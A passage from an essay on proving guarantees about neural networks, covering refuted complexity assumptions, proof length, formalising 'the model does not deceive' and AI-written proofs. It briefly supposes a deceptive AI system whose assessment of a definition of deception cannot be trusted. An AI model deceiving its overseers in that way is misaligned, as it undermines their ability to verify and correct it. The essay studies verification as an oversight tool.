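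The refutation of ETH shows that some proofs can be shorter than people had reason to expect. ETH never implied that proofs have to be long, because it concerned the time needed to find an answer, and a proof can be much shorter than the search for it. For an unsatisfiable formula, a record of the new algorithm's run and a proof that the algorithm is correct together prove that no choice works. This proof has the same two parts as Gross and colleagues' proofs, with the algorithm in place of C and its correctness proof in place of Q. So every true claim about the networks built from 3-SAT formulas has a proof of subexponential length. Both new algorithms also count the satisfying choices, which is closer to measuring accuracy than to finding a single failure.

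These proofs would have no practical use. For a million variables, log log n is about as large as √(log n) in base 2, so even without the constant the bound gives almost no saving. Szeider calculated from OpenAI's paper, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that the algorithm tries every choice unless the formula has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. On any formula that fits in a computer's memory, the record of the algorithm's run would be a brute-force proof.

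The new algorithm probably doesn't help with ordinary ReLU networks either, although this is an inference. Fortnow notes that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. A verifier can already settle a claim about a network with r ReLUs by checking at most 2^r combinations of cases. Translating the claim into 3-SAT would require variables for the individual bits of the network's arithmetic, which usually far outnumber the ReLUs.

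Large networks seem to store many concepts as vectors that are almost perpendicular, so that they hardly interfere. Gross told Filan that proving how close to perpendicular they are requires comparing every pair, and that a faster method would mean solving open problems in computer science unless the vectors are arranged systematically. SETH supported a related limit. If it were true, no algorithm could take much less than n² steps to decide whether any two of n vectors are exactly perpendicular, once the vectors have somewhat more than log n entries. SETH no longer supports that limit, but this alone doesn't provide a faster method.

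Comparing every pair amounts to a matrix multiplication. Fortnow reports in *Open No More* (2026) that OpenAI released an algorithm that multiplies n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 steps. Such algorithms tend to save time only for matrices far larger than anyone uses.

In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog with Fortnow, lists two more hardness assumptions that failed at about the same time. One was that no algorithm can check whether any three of n whole numbers add up to zero in substantially fewer than n² steps. Anthropic's algorithm takes about n^1.9992 steps. In a draft from two years earlier, Gasarch had noted that the main evidence for these assumptions was that many people had failed to find better algorithms. There is more reason to believe P ≠ NP, because a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. Gasarch suggests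 replacing ETH with the assumption that, for some c between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps.

Neither NP-hardness nor any of these assumptions determines what happens with trained networks. "No short proof" describes how proof length grows over an infinite family of networks, so it doesn't imply anything about a particular one. The hard networks are built from formulas, while trained networks come from an algorithm that improves performance in small steps. That algorithm may favour structure that a proof can use, but it may also produce many small interactions without such structure. Complexity theory doesn't show which is more common, so researchers have to test this on trained networks.

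### Claims that nobody can state formally

A verifier needs a formal statement to prove. "The output is the largest of the four numbers" is easy to formalize, but nobody has a formal version of "the model does not deceive its users". Requiring true outputs would not capture this, because a model can mislead users with true statements and can also say false things by mistake. A definition would probably have to mention what the model represents as true and how its answer affects the user's beliefs.

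Researchers could try to use mechanistic explanations to define deception. For example, if they found a direction in a model's activations that appears to record whether the model represents a sentence as true, they could define deception as asserting a sentence that this direction marks as false. A verifier could then try to prove that the model never does this.

But this makes the explanation part of the claim. When Gross and colleagues use a wrong explanation to find a bound, the bound is probably low but still valid. If the direction actually records whether most people would agree with the sentence, the proof could be flawless and the guarantee would have little to do with deception. (This problem is an inference, not something that Gross and colleagues discuss.)

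A guarantee also needs a definition of the inputs it covers. For Max-of-4, Gross and colleagues count all 64^4 sequences equally. For a language model, "all sequences of ten tokens" is just as precise, but nearly all of them are gibberish that nobody will type. A list of recorded conversations is more realistic, but then the guarantee covers only those conversations. The proofs that Gross described to Filan for crosscoders work this way, since they include an encoded version of every text in the dataset. A second language model could also define which texts are likely. The guarantee would then depend on how well that model predicts what people write, and there is no formula for that either.

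Proof miners also spend much of their time deciding what the quantitative version of a statement should be, but they start from a precise theorem, so someone can compare the formal version with the intended one. For example, Szeider checked the formal statement of OpenAI's result on 3-SAT and found that it correctly expresses what OpenAI meant, though with a slightly weaker bound. Deception has no precise original to compare a formal statement with.

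This limit affects some claims much more than others. "The model never outputs this password" is easy to formalize, at least when the input length is capped. A small model that talks to people would raise the same questions as a large one, but people want guarantees about honesty mainly from large models.

### Reading every weight

A proof about particular weights has to take into account every weight whose value makes a difference to the claim. If one were left out, the proof would be equally valid for a network in which that weight is a billion.

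Reading the weights is not a serious obstacle by itself. A standard transformer uses nearly every weight to process a single token, so reading them all once takes about as much computation as running the model on one token. Computation that grows with the cube of the vocabulary size can also be manageable. The cubic proof for Max-of-4 took about 2^25 operations with a vocabulary of 64 tokens. With 50,000 tokens and the same growth, it would take about 1.6 × 10^16 operations, still far less than the computation needed to train a large language model.

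Additional layers are a bigger problem. In a one-layer model, each vector that the head reads depends on one token and its position, so a table of token pairs covers all the attention scores. In the second layer, each vector may depend on many tokens. Even if each vector depended on only two, a table of vector pairs would need 50,000^4, or about 6 × 10^18, entries. To avoid such a table, the proof has to show that most tokens hardly matter, which brings back the worst-case errors.

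The 2024 proofs by Gross and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, and the work from 2025 and 2026 discussed in earlier sections, suggest that model size matters less than what the guarantee covers.

| What the guarantee covers | Networks | Based on an explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on every possible input | One-layer networks for small mathematical tasks (Gross and colleagues; Wu and colleagues) | Yes |
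| A circuit matches the whole network within a region of inputs | Small image classifiers (Hadad and colleagues) | Yes |
| A stand-in matches the model within a region of activations | GPT-2, one layer at a time (Ladner and Althoff) | Yes |
| Small changes to a given input don't change the answer | Image classifiers with one to two billion weights (Hu and colleagues) | No |

Each guarantee for the billion-weight classifiers, which were designed to have limited gain, covers only the neighbourhood of one input, and a network can be confidently wrong throughout that neighbourhood. So far, guarantees that cover every possible input exist only for networks many thousands of times smaller.

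### If AI systems write the proofs

The best reason for optimism about premise 5 is that AI systems can now find hard proofs and write them in a form that a computer can check. Fortnow reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 major open problems, some of them with Lean proofs. Much of the difficulty with proofs about networks has been the labour of finding the right inequalities, dealing with the exceptions and bounding the rounding errors. If machines can do this easily, the networks in the first row of the table may be small only because few people have worked on such proofs.

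Formalising obvious facts can be tedious. In *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow discusses a proof that depends on a single elegant formula, and explains that Claude could formalise its probabilistic core without much trouble. The difficult part was showing that a simple machine can evaluate the formula in polynomial time, a step so obvious that Fortnow had not mentioned it in an earlier account. Fortnow gave this difficulty as a reason why OpenAI's release had no Lean proof for a result about computer memory. OpenAI then released one, and Fortnow added that readers could perhaps ignore the post.

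Proofs about networks contain many steps like this. An AI system could plausibly formalise Q, which Gross and colleagues proved on paper, and account for the difference between exact real numbers and floating-point arithmetic. It could also try thousands of ways to split the inputs into cases; Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies by hand. These possibilities are projected from success in other areas, since none of the AI results named here concerns a trained network.

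However, an AI system can only find proofs that exist. If the shortest proof of a 90% accuracy bound for some network has 10^40 steps, no amount of intelligence will make it checkable. Using AI to search helps if a short proof exists and people have missed it. We don't know how often this happens with large networks. A long, unsuccessful search by a capable system would be some evidence that no short proof exists, but the failed assumptions on Gasarch's list had survived many such searches by people.

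Gross is fairly optimistic about larger proofs and told Filan, "I haven't hit anything yet that seems like a fundamental total obstacle." One reason is that researchers can change the network as well as the proof. Some noise does nothing useful, and Gross was advising projects that try to remove it with further training. Other noise comes from circuits that do something important elsewhere, so researchers can't set it to zero. Gross suggests derandomisation for this second kind, replacing an arrangement that happens to work on average with a systematic one that provably works. For example, vectors that are almost perpendicular by chance could be replaced with vectors chosen so that a short calculation bounds their overlap.

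When no short proof can be found for a network, modifying the network is better than searching faster, because the modified network may have a short proof even if the original has none. AI systems could also do much of the redesign. The changes may reduce performance, however. The accuracy of Newhouse and colleagues' language model fell by almost half when they kept its total gain to at most 10. Nobody has yet shown that derandomisation works on a large language model without losing too much performance.

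ARC also wants to automate explanation but doubts that proofs are the right target, because structureless error has no short proof. It expects that an algorithm will have to produce most of the explanation of even the 432-parameter network. ARC calls its approach ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not "interpretability". Current AI systems may also be unable to solve every problem of this kind, since Fortnow notes that OpenAI's system solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received.

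The specification problem remains even if finding proofs becomes effortless. An AI system can propose a formal definition of deception, but people still have to judge whether it captures what they mean, since a potentially deceptive system's assessment would be unreliable. Machine checking confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement.

The 432-parameter network would be a good test of current automation. Its weights are public, anyone can measure success, and the computations are small enough for a laptop. A solution would be an estimate rather than a proof, but a system that can't explain why this network is right 95.3% of the time is unlikely to prove much about one with a billion times as many weights. The lack of a published solution is only weak evidence against automation, because it isn't clear that anyone has seriously tried the strongest AI systems on this problem.
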